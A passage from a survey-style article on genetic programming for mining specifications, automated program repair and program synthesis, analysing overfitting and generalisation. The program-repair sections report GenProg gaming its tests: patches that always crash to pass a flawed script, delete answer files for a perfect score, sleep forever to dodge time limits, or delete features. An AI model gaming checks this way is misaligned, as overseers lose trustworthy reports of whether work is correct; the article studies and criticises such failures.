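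The cross-validation result may still be optimistic because the recordings came from a single patient. Nenzi and colleagues note that breathing curves depend on the patient and the ventilator's settings, so cross-validation between one person's breaths can't show whether the rule would work on anyone else.

### EPIcuRus: assumptions that a model checker can test

A component of a larger system may fail tests on inputs it would never receive in practice, because the rest of the system keeps those inputs within limits that nobody wrote down. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) evolve these missing limits in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*. Their tool, EPIcuRus, looks for an environment assumption (a precondition on the component's input signals) that guarantees a given requirement on the outputs.

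The useless answer here is the assumption "false", which permits no inputs and so guarantees anything, whereas for postconditions it was "true". An assumption is sound if every input it permits meets the requirement, and informative if it permits as many inputs as possible. Gaaloul and colleagues want one that is both, which is the weakest sound assumption.

EPIcuRus first simulates the component on 300 inputs and records which ones pass. GP evolves an assumption from these results. A model checker, a program that tries to prove a requirement for all possible inputs, then tests whether the assumption is sound. The cycle repeats until time runs out, and half of each new population comes from the previous one.

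The fitness uses the simulated inputs alone:

```
soundness       = passing inputs permitted / all inputs permitted
informativeness = all inputs permitted / all inputs tested

if soundness < 1:   fitness = soundness
if soundness = 1:   fitness = 1 + informativeness
```

If an assumption permits 150 of the 300 inputs and one of those 150 fails, its fitness is 149/150, or 0.993. An assumption that permits only one input, which passes, has a higher fitness of 1.003. Among assumptions that permit no failing input, the most permissive has the highest fitness.

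That last rule widens the assumption until it reaches a failing test, but the true boundary may lie a little before that test. For one requirement on a controller for two water tanks, a sound assumption is that an input called t1h is below 0.58 or at least 2. In one run, GP returned "at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065", which is unsound because its lower limit is slightly too high. This is overfitting to a gap between the tests, and the model checker catches it. In one run, a random search returned "at least 2.0259", which is sound but excludes the whole lower range.

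Gaaloul and colleagues started with 94 requirements, most of them from an aerospace benchmark by Lockheed Martin. The model checker couldn't handle 27, and 48 others needed no assumption or could never hold. They combined the remaining 19 with different shapes of input signal to make 32 cases, then ran each method 100 times per case, for one hour each time.

| | GP | Decision trees | Random search |
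|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a sound assumption in at least one run | 31 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Share of all runs that found a sound assumption | 47.9% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| Random inputs permitted, on average | about 50 in 100 | about 30 in 100 | about 42 in 100 |

The first row makes GP look much better than it would in ordinary use. In two of its 31 successes, only one run in 100 worked. Across all runs, random search found sound assumptions slightly more often than GP did. On one requirement for a regulator, decision trees succeeded in 100 runs out of 100, random search in 91 and GP in 30. Gaaloul and colleagues attribute such results to the search for informative assumptions, which leads GP to ones that are only nearly sound. But when GP succeeded, it found weaker assumptions, and it succeeded at least occasionally where the answer had a complicated structure.

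All three methods failed in one case, which came from a real satellite. The satellite's attitude control component, which keeps it pointing the right way, should command almost no torque about one axis when the satellite is already on target. With help from the engineers, Gaaloul and colleagues worked out the assumption by hand, and found errors in the satellite's design documents in the process. The assumption requires a sum of ten terms to stay between −1 and 1, and the model checker could neither prove nor refute that it was sound.

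They then ran EPIcuRus on the satellite in two ways. With 3,000 tests and five hours per run, GP usually found the two terms that matter most. Each appeared in 59 to 88 of the 100 runs, depending on the side of the inequality. The other eight terms, which hardly affect the sum, seldom appeared. The coefficients were rough, with average errors of 247 to 679 against true values of 783 and −332. The model checker couldn't prove any of these assumptions.

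For the second version, Gaaloul and colleagues cut the search from 100 generations to 10 and narrowed the range of constants to get simpler formulas. This time the model checker proved the assumption sound in 16 of 100 runs. A typical sound assumption requires a weighted sum of the satellite's rotation speeds about two axes to stay small, which rules out many inputs that would have been fine. With this model checker, an engineer can therefore have a proof or a fuller description, but not both. The engineers found both kinds of assumption useful, but they had also told the researchers in advance that two inequalities would be enough, which made the search much easier.

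*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) tests assumptions with a falsifier instead of a model checker. The method tries STL formulas from short to long and fits their constants with a decision tree. The falsifier then looks for an input that satisfies the assumption but makes the component break its requirement. If it finds one, that input joins the bad examples and the search for a formula resumes. This works on components that a model checker can't handle, but a failure to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than a proof.

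### Learning without bad examples

ROGE needs labelled signals, and EPIcuRus needs a requirement to test them against, but often only recordings are available. *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming* (Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi, 2021) used the positions and speeds of 5,678 vehicles on real roads, with no indication of who was driving well. It evolved STL formulas with Whigham's tree-based method, and used the grammar to limit the formulas' size and how deeply they could nest time operators.

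With only one class of signal, there is no gap between class means to measure, and rewarding high robustness would again favor loose formulas such as "always below 1,000". Pigozzi and colleagues reward tightness instead. A tight formula has a robustness close to zero on every recording, so the vehicles only just satisfy or violate it. For the car at the start of this section, the tight formula is "always below 48", where 48 is the car's top speed.

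Tightness rules out very loose thresholds, but it doesn't rule out every vacuous formula. If a car stops at a light, "the speed is never less than 0" has a robustness of exactly 0 over that stretch, so it counts as tight even though it is true of every car. Like an assertion inferred from a faulty program, a tight rule describes what happens, which may not be what should happen. If most drivers on a road are speeding, the tightest speed limit that fits the data will be above the legal one.

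*BUSTLE* (Pigozzi, Nenzi and Medvet, 2024) addresses a middle case, where all the training signals are known to be normal. The tool learns a formula from these and flags a new signal as anomalous if its robustness falls below a chosen threshold. The researchers used anomalous signals only for testing, which is a proper check on whether the formula is vacuous, and they report low error rates on both normal and anomalous signals. The tool can also learn from two classes, using a grammar in place of ROGE's hand-picked starting formulas. In that setting, they found it as good as or better than recent methods based on enumeration and decision trees.

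### Faster rivals

Some newer methods use ROGE's score without the evolution. Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, built a database of about ten million short formulas. Each is stored with 1,000 numbers that describe its behaviour on random signals, so formulas that behave alike have similar numbers. Their method uses Bayesian optimisation to search for numbers that should give a high G, then retrieves the formula in the database whose numbers are closest.

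Building the database took about 20 hours but only has to be done once. On the ship tracks, the search then took 12 seconds, compared with 73 for ROGE on a laptop, and found almost the same rule, that y is at least 23.19 until x is at most 32.56. The reported error rate is 0.07, compared with zero for ROGE. However, the precision and recall printed beside it imply an error rate of only about 0.015, so one of these figures is presumably wrong. Saveri and Bortolussi also chose the formula they display by its error on the test set, so there is no independent test of that formula.

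*Bridging Logic and Learning* (Candussio, Saveri and colleagues, 2025) replaced the database with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which writes a formula from the list of numbers. The transformer can produce formulas that aren't in the database, but they were often invalid when the numbers were unlike those in its training data. A search took about two to five minutes. On recordings of people moving or keeping still, one version had an average error rate of 0.14, while the database method had made no errors.

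Exact methods are well ahead for sequences of true-or-false events. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents BOLT, which lists all small formulas in a simpler temporal logic, discards those that classify the sequences the same way as another, and joins the rest with "and" and "or" until one combination accepts every good sequence and rejects every bad one. BOLT solved 14,374 of 15,595 benchmark tasks within a minute each, compared with 11,468 for Scarlet, the previous leading tool of its type.

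However, a formula that separates the good and bad sequences perfectly may only have memorised them. Bathie and colleagues prove that a separating formula exists whenever, for each pair of a good and a bad sequence, some small formula accepts the good one and rejects the bad one. Their proof builds the separating formula by describing each good sequence in as much detail as the small formulas allow and joining the descriptions with "or". The result is a list of the training examples, like the memorising formula for `abs`. BOLT searches for a much shorter formula, but the benchmark measures only speed and formula size, so it can't show how often the result holds for new sequences. A single mislabelled sequence would also force BOLT to find a formula that fits the mistake, whereas ROGE works with averages and can leave that sequence misclassified.

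The best remaining argument for GP is that it can search for formulas with too many possible shapes to list in advance. The formulas in Saveri and Bortolussi's database have at most five nodes and compare one variable at a time with a constant, so none of them could express the satellite's assumption, which adds and multiplies several signals. Even there, some of GP's success comes from the grammar, since Gaaloul and colleagues' random search used the same grammar without evolution and found a sound assumption just as often.

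## What happens when passing a test suite counts as a repair?

The searches described so far start from a program or a set of recordings and look for a specification. Automated program repair instead treats a test suite as the specification and changes a buggy program until every test passes. A test suite is a weak specification because most tests check the program on only one input and don't constrain what it does on others. GenProg, the best-known repair tool based on GP, produced many programs that passed their tests but were still broken.

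### How GenProg searches for a patch

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates the tool of the same name on nullhttpd, a small web server. When a browser submits a form, it sends a POST request that includes the length of the data to follow. The server did not check this length, so an attacker could send a negative one, overflow a block of memory and take control of the server. GenProg received seven tests. The server passed the six that covered ordinary requests and failed the one that sent the attack and then requested the home page.

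1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. This is fault localisation. A statement that only the failing test executes gets a weight of 1, and one that passing tests also execute gets 0.01 or 0. GenProg never changes a statement that the failing test doesn't reach.
2. It creates candidates by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of another statement after it, or swapping two statements. Statements with a high weight change most often. The copies come from anywhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it in another.
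3. It scores each candidate. Every test that the original program passed is worth 1 point, and every test that it failed is worth 10.
4. It repeats the usual GP loop until a candidate passes every test, with only 40 candidates and at most ten generations per setting.
5. It trims the winning patch by discarding every edit that makes no difference to the tests.

Another function in nullhttpd already checked the stated length. GenProg's patch sent POST requests through that function, which closed the hole and kept the feature. But this result depended on the tests. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, recalls an early attempt by the GenProg team with only five tests of normal behaviour, which evidently didn't cover POST requests. GenProg removed the POST feature. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair.

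### Why one failing test barely guides the search

In the web server example, the original program scores 6 and a full repair scores 16. Suppose a repair needs two edits, and neither changes any test result on its own. A candidate with only one of these edits still scores 6, the same as a candidate with a useless edit, so selection can't favour the partial repair. A test only passes or fails, whereas robustness in temporal logic gives a near miss a better score than a distant one.

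A candidate can score above 6 only by passing the failing test. One that passes it but breaks all six others scores 10, so it still ranks above the original program.

According to *Automated Program Repair*, a lecture on later work with GenProg, about 99% of candidates have identical test results. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) argues that genetic search can easily become random search under these conditions. It cites RSRepair, a tool that tries similar edits at random and reportedly finds patches in fewer attempts than GenProg.

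### Most reported repairs failed their own tests

In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs, for about $8 each. Qi and colleagues ran the programs with these patches and compared the outputs with the correct ones. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch gave the correct output on every test that GenProg had supposedly used to accept it.

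The fault was in the code that ran the tests. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 conventionally means nothing went wrong. For libtiff, an image file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the exit code was 0 and did not examine the image. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy. This check let through 137 wrong patches out of 155.

The test script for PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP. GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so each candidate ran its own tests. GenProg also read only part of the number the run returned. If the patched version crashed, that part could be 0, which counted as a pass. This accounts for another 167 wrong patches out of 196. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 failed the test suite, and all 304 were for the two programs.

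Weimer had described the PHP problem in his talk two years earlier, where he summarised GenProg's fix as "always segfault", meaning always crash. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected three more cases from the same project:

- Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked GenProg to repair a sorting program. Their tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order.
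- In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the evaluator gave a perfect score to that candidate and to all the others.
- A limit on processor time was meant to stop programs that ran forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

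The sorting test worked as written but was too weak, because a full postcondition for sorting also requires the output to contain the same items as the input. Held-out tests with the same check would also have accepted the empty list. Deleting the answer files is a purer case of evaluator exploitation. It also ruined the search, since selection can't separate good programs from bad ones when they all have a perfect score.

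Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they can't show how often such things happen. Qi and colleagues measured the frequency on one benchmark, where flaws in the evaluator account for almost three quarters of GenProg's accepted patches.

### Patches that delete the problem

The other 110 patches did pass the test suite. Qi and colleagues call these patches plausible and checked whether each was also correct. Only five were, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs. For every plausible patch they judged wrong, the researchers wrote a test that the patched program failed.

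Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or to inserting one early return or exit. Often the failing test was the only one that used the buggy feature. Removing the feature made that test pass and broke nothing else the suite checked.

Some of these deletions were dangerous. In libtiff, a badly written check for integer overflow rejected some valid input. No test required the check to reject anything, so the patches removed it. That brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for gzip, a program that compresses files, left it unable to decompress non-empty files.

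To find out how much the rest of GenProg contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order, without evolution, and has fewer than 1,700 candidates for each bug. The table compares Kali with GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a repair tool that searches without randomness.

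| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Bugs reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a deletion | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 | all |

Kali did at least as well as the other three on both counts. Its inventors don't recommend it for fixing bugs, but they found its patches useful for locating them, because the code Kali deleted was often the code that the developers later changed.

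Le Goues and colleagues had already defended some deletions in their 2012 paper. One patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, removed a loop that read large tag numbers, so the server could no longer handle tags above 127. They argued that this was harmless because the protocol defines only about 30 tags. Another patch stopped an attack by disabling single-character replacement in PHP strings, and they compared this to running a system in a safe mode. The OpenLDAP argument is convincing, but it relies on knowledge of the protocol that wasn't in the tests, so GenProg would have accepted the same deletion if the protocol had defined 500 tags.

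### Better tests, no patches

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added the tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced one. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. The researchers added a test for each of those two bugs and ran GenProg again, and it found no patches.

They offer two explanations. GenProg may be unable to make the correct patch, since it only deletes and rearranges existing statements. SPR, a newer tool that uses different edits, can make correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg can make only three of those patches. Alternatively, GenProg may be able to make the correct patch, but the search can't find it because the fitness function gives so little guidance. The first problem is probably the bigger one, because better guidance can't help the search find a patch that GenProg can't make.

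This result is less encouraging than the anecdotes from Lehman and colleagues, in which fixing the evaluator eventually led to properly repaired programs. Still, finding no patch is better than accepting a wrong one that looks like a success.

Long and Rinard, who wrote the paper with two others, also created SPR, so they had some interest in GenProg doing badly. But they published the tests that expose the wrong patches, so their verdicts are easy to check. The benchmark was also harder than it sounds, because by their own count 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program does rather than faults.

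### Patches on held-out tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) studied overfitting more systematically, on much smaller programs. They collected 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six assignments in a beginners' course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the task description. The researchers generated most of the other with a tool that searches for inputs to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. One suite could therefore guide the repair while the other supplied held-out cases.

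GenProg found at least one patch for 466 of the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. The median patch passed all the tests used to build it but only 75% of the generated ones. Each assignment had six to ten generated tests, so a typical patch failed about two. RSRepair, which the paper calls TrpAutoRepair, its earlier name, had the same median. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one.

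GenProg produced patches that did worse on the held-out suite when it received only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically significant, but it explained little of the variation between patches.

The origin of the tests had a larger effect. Patches built with the instructor's tests did fairly well on the generated tests, but those built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's. Tests that cover every branch of a correct solution evidently don't fully specify what an incorrect program should do.

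One assignment asked for the median of three numbers, and its generated suite had these six tests:

```
median(0, 0, 0) = 0      median(0, 1, 0) = 0
median(2, 0, 1) = 1      median(0, 2, 1) = 1
median(0, 0, 1) = 0      median(0, 2, 3) = 2
```

A student's program failed only one of six tests, (2, 0, 1), because it had no rule for a third number between a larger first number and a smaller second one. In one run, GenProg rearranged the code so that the program returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The patched program passed all six tests, because (2, 0, 1) is the only one whose second number is smaller than its first, and its correct answer is the third number. But for (8, 6, 2) the patched program returns 2, where the original correctly returned 6. On the instructor's seven tests, the original program passed six and the patched one passed five.

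Another run on the same program and tests produced a patch that returns the third number only if no earlier rule applies. The patch keeps the student's checks for equal numbers, which are correct because if two of three numbers are equal, the median is that number. The patch is therefore right for every input. Smith and colleagues call it a reasonable solution but mistakenly describe those checks as faulty. Both patches have perfect fitness, and chance decided which one each run returned, as it could with the two top-scoring postconditions for `abs`.

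Smith and colleagues also tested whether trimming patches reduces overfitting, as a preference for short formulas is meant to. They compared GenProg's patches before and after trimming and found no significant difference. One reason is that a wrong rule can be as short as the right one, as the bad median patch shows. Trimming also relies on the same tests as the search, so it can't detect an edit that matters only for untested inputs.

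Combining several patches for the same bug and taking a majority vote on the output barely helped either.

The students overfitted too, and their final programs often failed some of the generated tests. They couldn't see the instructor's tests, but after each submission they learned how many their program had passed, and their grade depended on that number. GenProg gets almost the same feedback, although the students also had a written description of the task. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the students' repairs and the tools'. Matching beginners is a low standard for a tool meant to patch web servers, but the result suggests that part of the problem comes from working towards a test count, whether a person or a program is doing it.

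### How repair researchers responded

GenProg's developers didn't dispute that tests were the weak point. Claire Le Goues, the lead author of the 2012 papers, co-wrote the overfitting study, and Qi and colleagues thank Weimer for comments on their draft. Weimer had already said in his 2013 talk that a repair is only as good as the technique or the test suite, whichever is worse. He suggested checking, for every test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it.

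Weimer also proposed combining inferred invariants with artificial faults to get partial specifications for repair tools, much as GAssert later did for assertions. He warned that common behaviour may not be correct, and a program that needs repair is known to have a bug.

Other researchers replaced the evolutionary search with exact reasoning. Angelix, for example, treats a suspicious expression as an unknown, works out which values would make the tests pass, and uses a solver to build an expression that produces those values. Le, Thung and colleagues found in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (2018) that Angelix and similar tools also overfit.

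In one example of Angelix's method, x is 1, y is 2 and the expression has to equal 1. Both `y - x` and `x` satisfy this. Angelix chooses whichever is closer to the original code, so it would replace a faulty `x - y` with `y - x`. This is a sensible guess, but it relies on the assumption that programmers make small mistakes, and the solver can't confirm it without another test.

Prophet, which Long and Rinard built after SPR, takes a different approach. It learns what good patches look like from changes people have made to open-source code, and tries the most similar candidates first. Qi and colleagues report that it fixed 14 of the 105 bugs correctly, compared with GenProg's two. Prophet still required patches to pass the tests, so the improvement came from better candidates and a better order for trying them.

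### Patch overfitting in 2025 and 2026

Language models, which now write most automatic patches, extend Prophet's idea by learning from far more human code, so they should propose fewer absurd deletions than GenProg did. But a plausible-looking patch can still be wrong on inputs that no test covers, and a reviewer may find that error harder to spot than a missing feature.

Researchers don't treat the problem as solved. *Decided or Open?* (2026) is about how to compare repair tools when nobody knows which of their patches are correct, a question that would hardly arise if passing the tests were enough. It cites Yu and colleagues (2026), who strengthened a benchmark's tests and concluded that its published success rates were inflated, and Xu and Wu (2026), who asked how much of the evidence for patches by language models actually tests the bug.

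Some researchers try to detect overfitted patches after the search, but a 2026 paper by Williams and colleagues is about the practical shortcomings of those detectors. Overfitted patches are also a concern in security, where a wrong patch can leave a vulnerability open while people believe it is fixed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) examines the tests used to judge such patches, and it still cites Smith and colleagues' 2015 study of student programs.

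## Do programs evolved from examples work on new inputs?

GenProg changes a few statements in a program that a person wrote. Other GP systems write the whole program, guided by examples such as "for the input −3, return 3", which is called program synthesis. Like a test suite, the examples are only a partial specification, so a program can match them all and still be wrong.

Researchers routinely test evolved programs on cases held out from training. They count a run as a success only if its program passes every training case and every held-out case, so a program that gets 999 of 1,000 held-out cases right is a failure. The generalisation rate is the share of programs with a perfect training score that also pass all the held-out cases.

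### PushGP, grammars and two sets of exercises

PushGP evolves programs in Push, a language designed for GP. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data. An instruction takes its arguments from the top of the relevant stacks and puts its result on the stack for that result's type. For example, `3 4 + 5 <` puts 3 and 4 on the integer stack, replaces them with 7, puts 5 on top, then checks whether 7 is less than 5 and puts "false" on the Boolean stack. An instruction that finds too few arguments does nothing. Any sequence of instructions is therefore a valid program, so random changes can't break the syntax. The instructions still waiting to run are also kept on a stack, which lets a program skip or repeat parts of itself.

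The main alternative is grammar-guided GP, which uses a grammar like the one for `abs` with loops, conditions and assignments added. It usually produces Python, which programmers can use directly, whereas hardly anyone uses Push outside GP research.

Most studies test these systems on one of two sets of exercises. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collected 29 problems, now called PSB1, with 23 from an online textbook and six from the student assignments that Smith and colleagues used to study program repair. Each problem has between 25 and 200 training cases, and most have 1,000 or 2,000 held-out cases. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) added 25 harder problems, mostly from programming websites, with 200 training cases and 2,000 held-out cases each. It left out any problem that PushGP solved in more than 60% of runs.

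### Lexicase selection

Tournament selection ranks candidates by their total score. Lexicase selection, which most recent systems use, looks at one training case at a time. To choose a parent, it does the following:

1. Put the training cases in a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case.
3. Among those, keep only the best on the second case, and so on.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If the cases run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

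Each new parent gets a new random order. Suppose the task is to compute the absolute value, the training inputs are 3, 7, −4 and −6, and the population contains three programs. The table gives each program's error on each input.

| Program | 3 | 7 | −4 | −6 | Total error | Chance of selection by lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return x | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 1/2 |
| return −x | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1/2 |
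| return 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A tournament among all three picks "return 5", which is wrong on every input. Lexicase never picks it, because only "return x" is left if 3 or 7 comes first, and only "return −x" if −4 or −6 does. Both of these programs survive, and the correct program needs both.

Lexicase can also protect a program that has memorised one answer. If we add "return 3" to the population, its errors are 0, 4, 1 and 3. It ties with "return x" when the input 3 comes first, and then wins if the next input is negative. It has a 1/6 chance of being selected, even though it does nothing to compute absolute values.

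PushGP solved 22 of the 29 problems in PSB1 with lexicase selection and 13 with tournament selection, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of 100 runs succeeded. On the problem of replacing spaces with line breaks, switching from tournament to lexicase selection raised the number of successful runs from 8 to 51.

### How often a perfect score carries over

*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) reports how many of those lexicase runs ended with a perfect training score. Combining these counts with the successes from the 2015 paper gives a generalisation rate for each problem.

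| Problem | Perfect on training cases | Also perfect on held-out cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace spaces with line breaks | 54 | 51 | 94% |
| Smallest of four numbers | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| Is one list the reverse of the other? | 97 | 78 | 80% |
| Median of three numbers | 93 | 45 | 48% |
| Position of the last zero in a list | 78 | 21 | 27% |
| Is a number small, large or in between? | 33 | 5 | 15% |
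| Are three strings in increasing order of length? | 60 | 7 | 12% |
| Does one word contain all the letters of another? | 14 | 0 | 0% |

GenProg had only six tests when it overfitted on the median problem. PushGP had 100 training cases, but about half of the programs that passed all of them were still wrong.

Helmuth and Kelly blame part of the problem on yes-or-no answers, which a program can easily get right for the wrong reasons. That fits the last two rows, but programs that check for reversed lists generalized fairly well despite giving yes-or-no answers. Programs that find the last zero generalized badly, even though the answer can be any of up to 50 positions.

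Grammar-guided GP has the same trouble. Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, varied the number of training cases for three PSB1 problems. "Count Odds" is to count the odd numbers in a list, "Grade" is to convert an exam score into a letter using four given thresholds, and "Small or Large" is the sixth problem in the table above. Each entry gives the percentage of runs with a perfect score on the training cases, then the percentage on the held-out cases.

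| Training cases | Count Odds | Grade | Small or Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43, 28 | 83, 4 | 94, 2 |
| 50 | 59, 46 | 86, 12 | 79, 11 |
| 100 | 70, 64 | 81, 23 | 91, 35 |
| 200 | 83, 81 | 93, 45 | 89, 43 |

With 25 cases, almost every run on the Small or Large problem produced a program that fitted the examples, but almost all of these programs failed on new inputs. Fewer runs fitted the Count Odds examples, but the programs they produced were much more likely to be right, presumably because a program is unlikely to count odd numbers correctly by accident.

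Small or Large is simple enough to show what goes wrong. A correct program returns "small" below 1,000, "large" from 2,000 up, and an empty string in between. The inputs run from −10,000 to 10,000, so only about one in 20 falls in the middle band. If 25 training inputs are random, there is a 64% chance that at most one of them does. Suppose that the only one is 1,544. This program, written here as an illustration, then has a perfect training score:

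```
def small_or_large(n):
    if n == 1544: return ""
    if n < 1700: return "small"
    return "large"
```

The first line memorises a training case. The program is wrong for the other 999 numbers in the middle band but gets about 95% of random inputs right.

Held-out cases would expose this program, but they can miss smaller errors. If an otherwise correct program put the lower threshold at 1,001, it would be wrong only for the input 1,000, and a thousand random held-out cases would include that input about 5% of the time. Both suites therefore add hand-picked edge cases to the random ones.

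*On the Generalizability of Programs Synthesized by Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (Sobania, 2021) found that lexicase makes overfitting worse on problems with few possible outputs. For one such problem, lexicase produced longer programs with more branches and loops than the other selection methods did. This would be expected if lexicase favours programs that handle individual cases separately, as it favoured "return 3".

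The rates are much better on PSB2, where Helmuth and Kelly's figures imply that about 90% of the PushGP programs that passed every training case also passed the held-out cases. The lowest rates were 0% for the distance a bouncing ball travels (two programs), 67% for the greatest common divisor and 74% for checking the length of a tweet. However, Helmuth and Kelly deliberately included only one problem with a yes-or-no answer, and they simplified every program before testing it. PushGP also solved only 13 of the 25 problems, and many problems had no programs that passed the training cases and could be tested on new inputs.

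*Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) gives a similar figure for a different set of tasks, which involve manipulating lists. Of the 65 GP programs with perfect scores, 57 (88%) also passed 100 new examples, compared with 133 of 141 (94%) for the paper's own method.

### Simplifying programs after the run

Evolved Push programs usually contain instructions that don't affect the training score. In 2017, Helmuth and colleagues tested whether removing these instructions helps programs work on new inputs. Their procedure deletes one or two random pieces of the finished program and reruns it on the training cases. It keeps the shorter program if the error on every case is unchanged, and otherwise restores the pieces. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes about as much computation as ten generations of evolution.

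Five variants of the simplification procedure were applied, 100 times each, to about 900 programs with perfect training scores on 24 problems. Average program size usually fell by half or more. Before simplification, 65% of the programs passed the held-out cases, and afterwards 76% did. Simplification repaired a wrong program about a third of the time and broke a correct one about 1% of the time. These totals give most weight to the easy problems, because two of them contributed 100 programs each and several hard ones contributed fewer than ten.

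Deleting code that has no effect on the training cases can still change what a program does on other inputs. Some evolved programs used the number of instructions waiting to run as a numerical constant. Deleting one of those instructions changes the constant, even if the program would never have run it. To avoid this, two of the five variants could replace an instruction with a blank instead of deleting it, but this made no significant difference to generalisation.

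The exception was Double Letters, where a program must double every letter in a text and triple every exclamation mark. Simplification didn't affect five of the six programs. The sixth was correct before simplification, but only 37 of the 100 versions simplified by one variant of the procedure were still correct. The original program evidently contained code needed only for inputs missing from the training set.

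Simplification also can't remove memorised answers that raise the training score. In the Small or Large program above, deleting the line about 1,544 would lower that score, so simplification would keep it. The problems where programs generalised worst were among those where programs stayed largest after simplification. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that these programs consist of many separate fixes for individual cases.

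Trimming didn't help GenProg's patches in the same way, probably because a patch makes only a few edits to human-written code, so there is much less to remove.

Sobania's remedy is to continue the run after finding the first program with a perfect training score, collect more such programs, and return the smallest. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) supports this with a different search method. Of its programs with perfect training scores, 79.9% generalised, as did 100% of those from runs that reached the smallest size found for a problem. But finding that size took many runs, and whether small size itself prevents overfitting is a separate question.

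### Language models on the same exercises

*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared PushGP with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on PSB2. GPT-4o received the training examples, an English description of the task, or both. Each method had 100 attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| | Tasks solved with 200 training cases | Tasks solved with 50 training cases |
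|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples only | 17 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| GPT-4o, both | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The totals don't show how much the two systems differed in reliability. With both kinds of information and 200 cases, GPT-4o succeeded in at least 97 of 100 attempts on ten tasks, while PushGP's best result on any task was 82. Each PushGP run executed candidate programs up to 60 million times, whereas GPT-4o wrote one program per attempt.

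A text description of a task can clarify what the examples leave ambiguous. The "Fuel Cost" task is to divide each number in a list by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results. Given only examples, PushGP succeeded in 56 of 100 attempts. GPT-4o succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts from examples alone, but every time from the description.

PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o never did, which Hernandez and colleagues take as a reason to keep both tools. This is weak evidence, because PushGP succeeded at most three times in 100 on four of the five. GPT-4o's failures also look suspicious, since it solved all 17 tasks whose answers are whole numbers, text or true-or-false values, but only one of the eight whose answers are decimals or lists. One of its seven failures was the straight-line distance between two points, a textbook formula that an older model got right in 2021. Rounding or the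 format of the answers may well have caused some of these seven failures, which include all five tasks that only PushGP solved.

The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) is older still, and tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 problems in PSB1, against 25 for the best kinds of GP, and 15 of the 25 in PSB2, against 17. It had ten attempts per problem, while the GP figures combined the successes of many papers, most of which used 100 runs.

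None of these comparisons gives a generalisation rate for the language models. Each reports how often a program passed all the cases, but not how often one passed the training cases and then failed on new inputs.

### Is the comparison fair?

The language models had probably seen many of the exercises before. When Sobania and his co-authors typed "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed the description of a coin-changing exercise and wrote a function for it using American coins, although they hadn't specified which coins to use.

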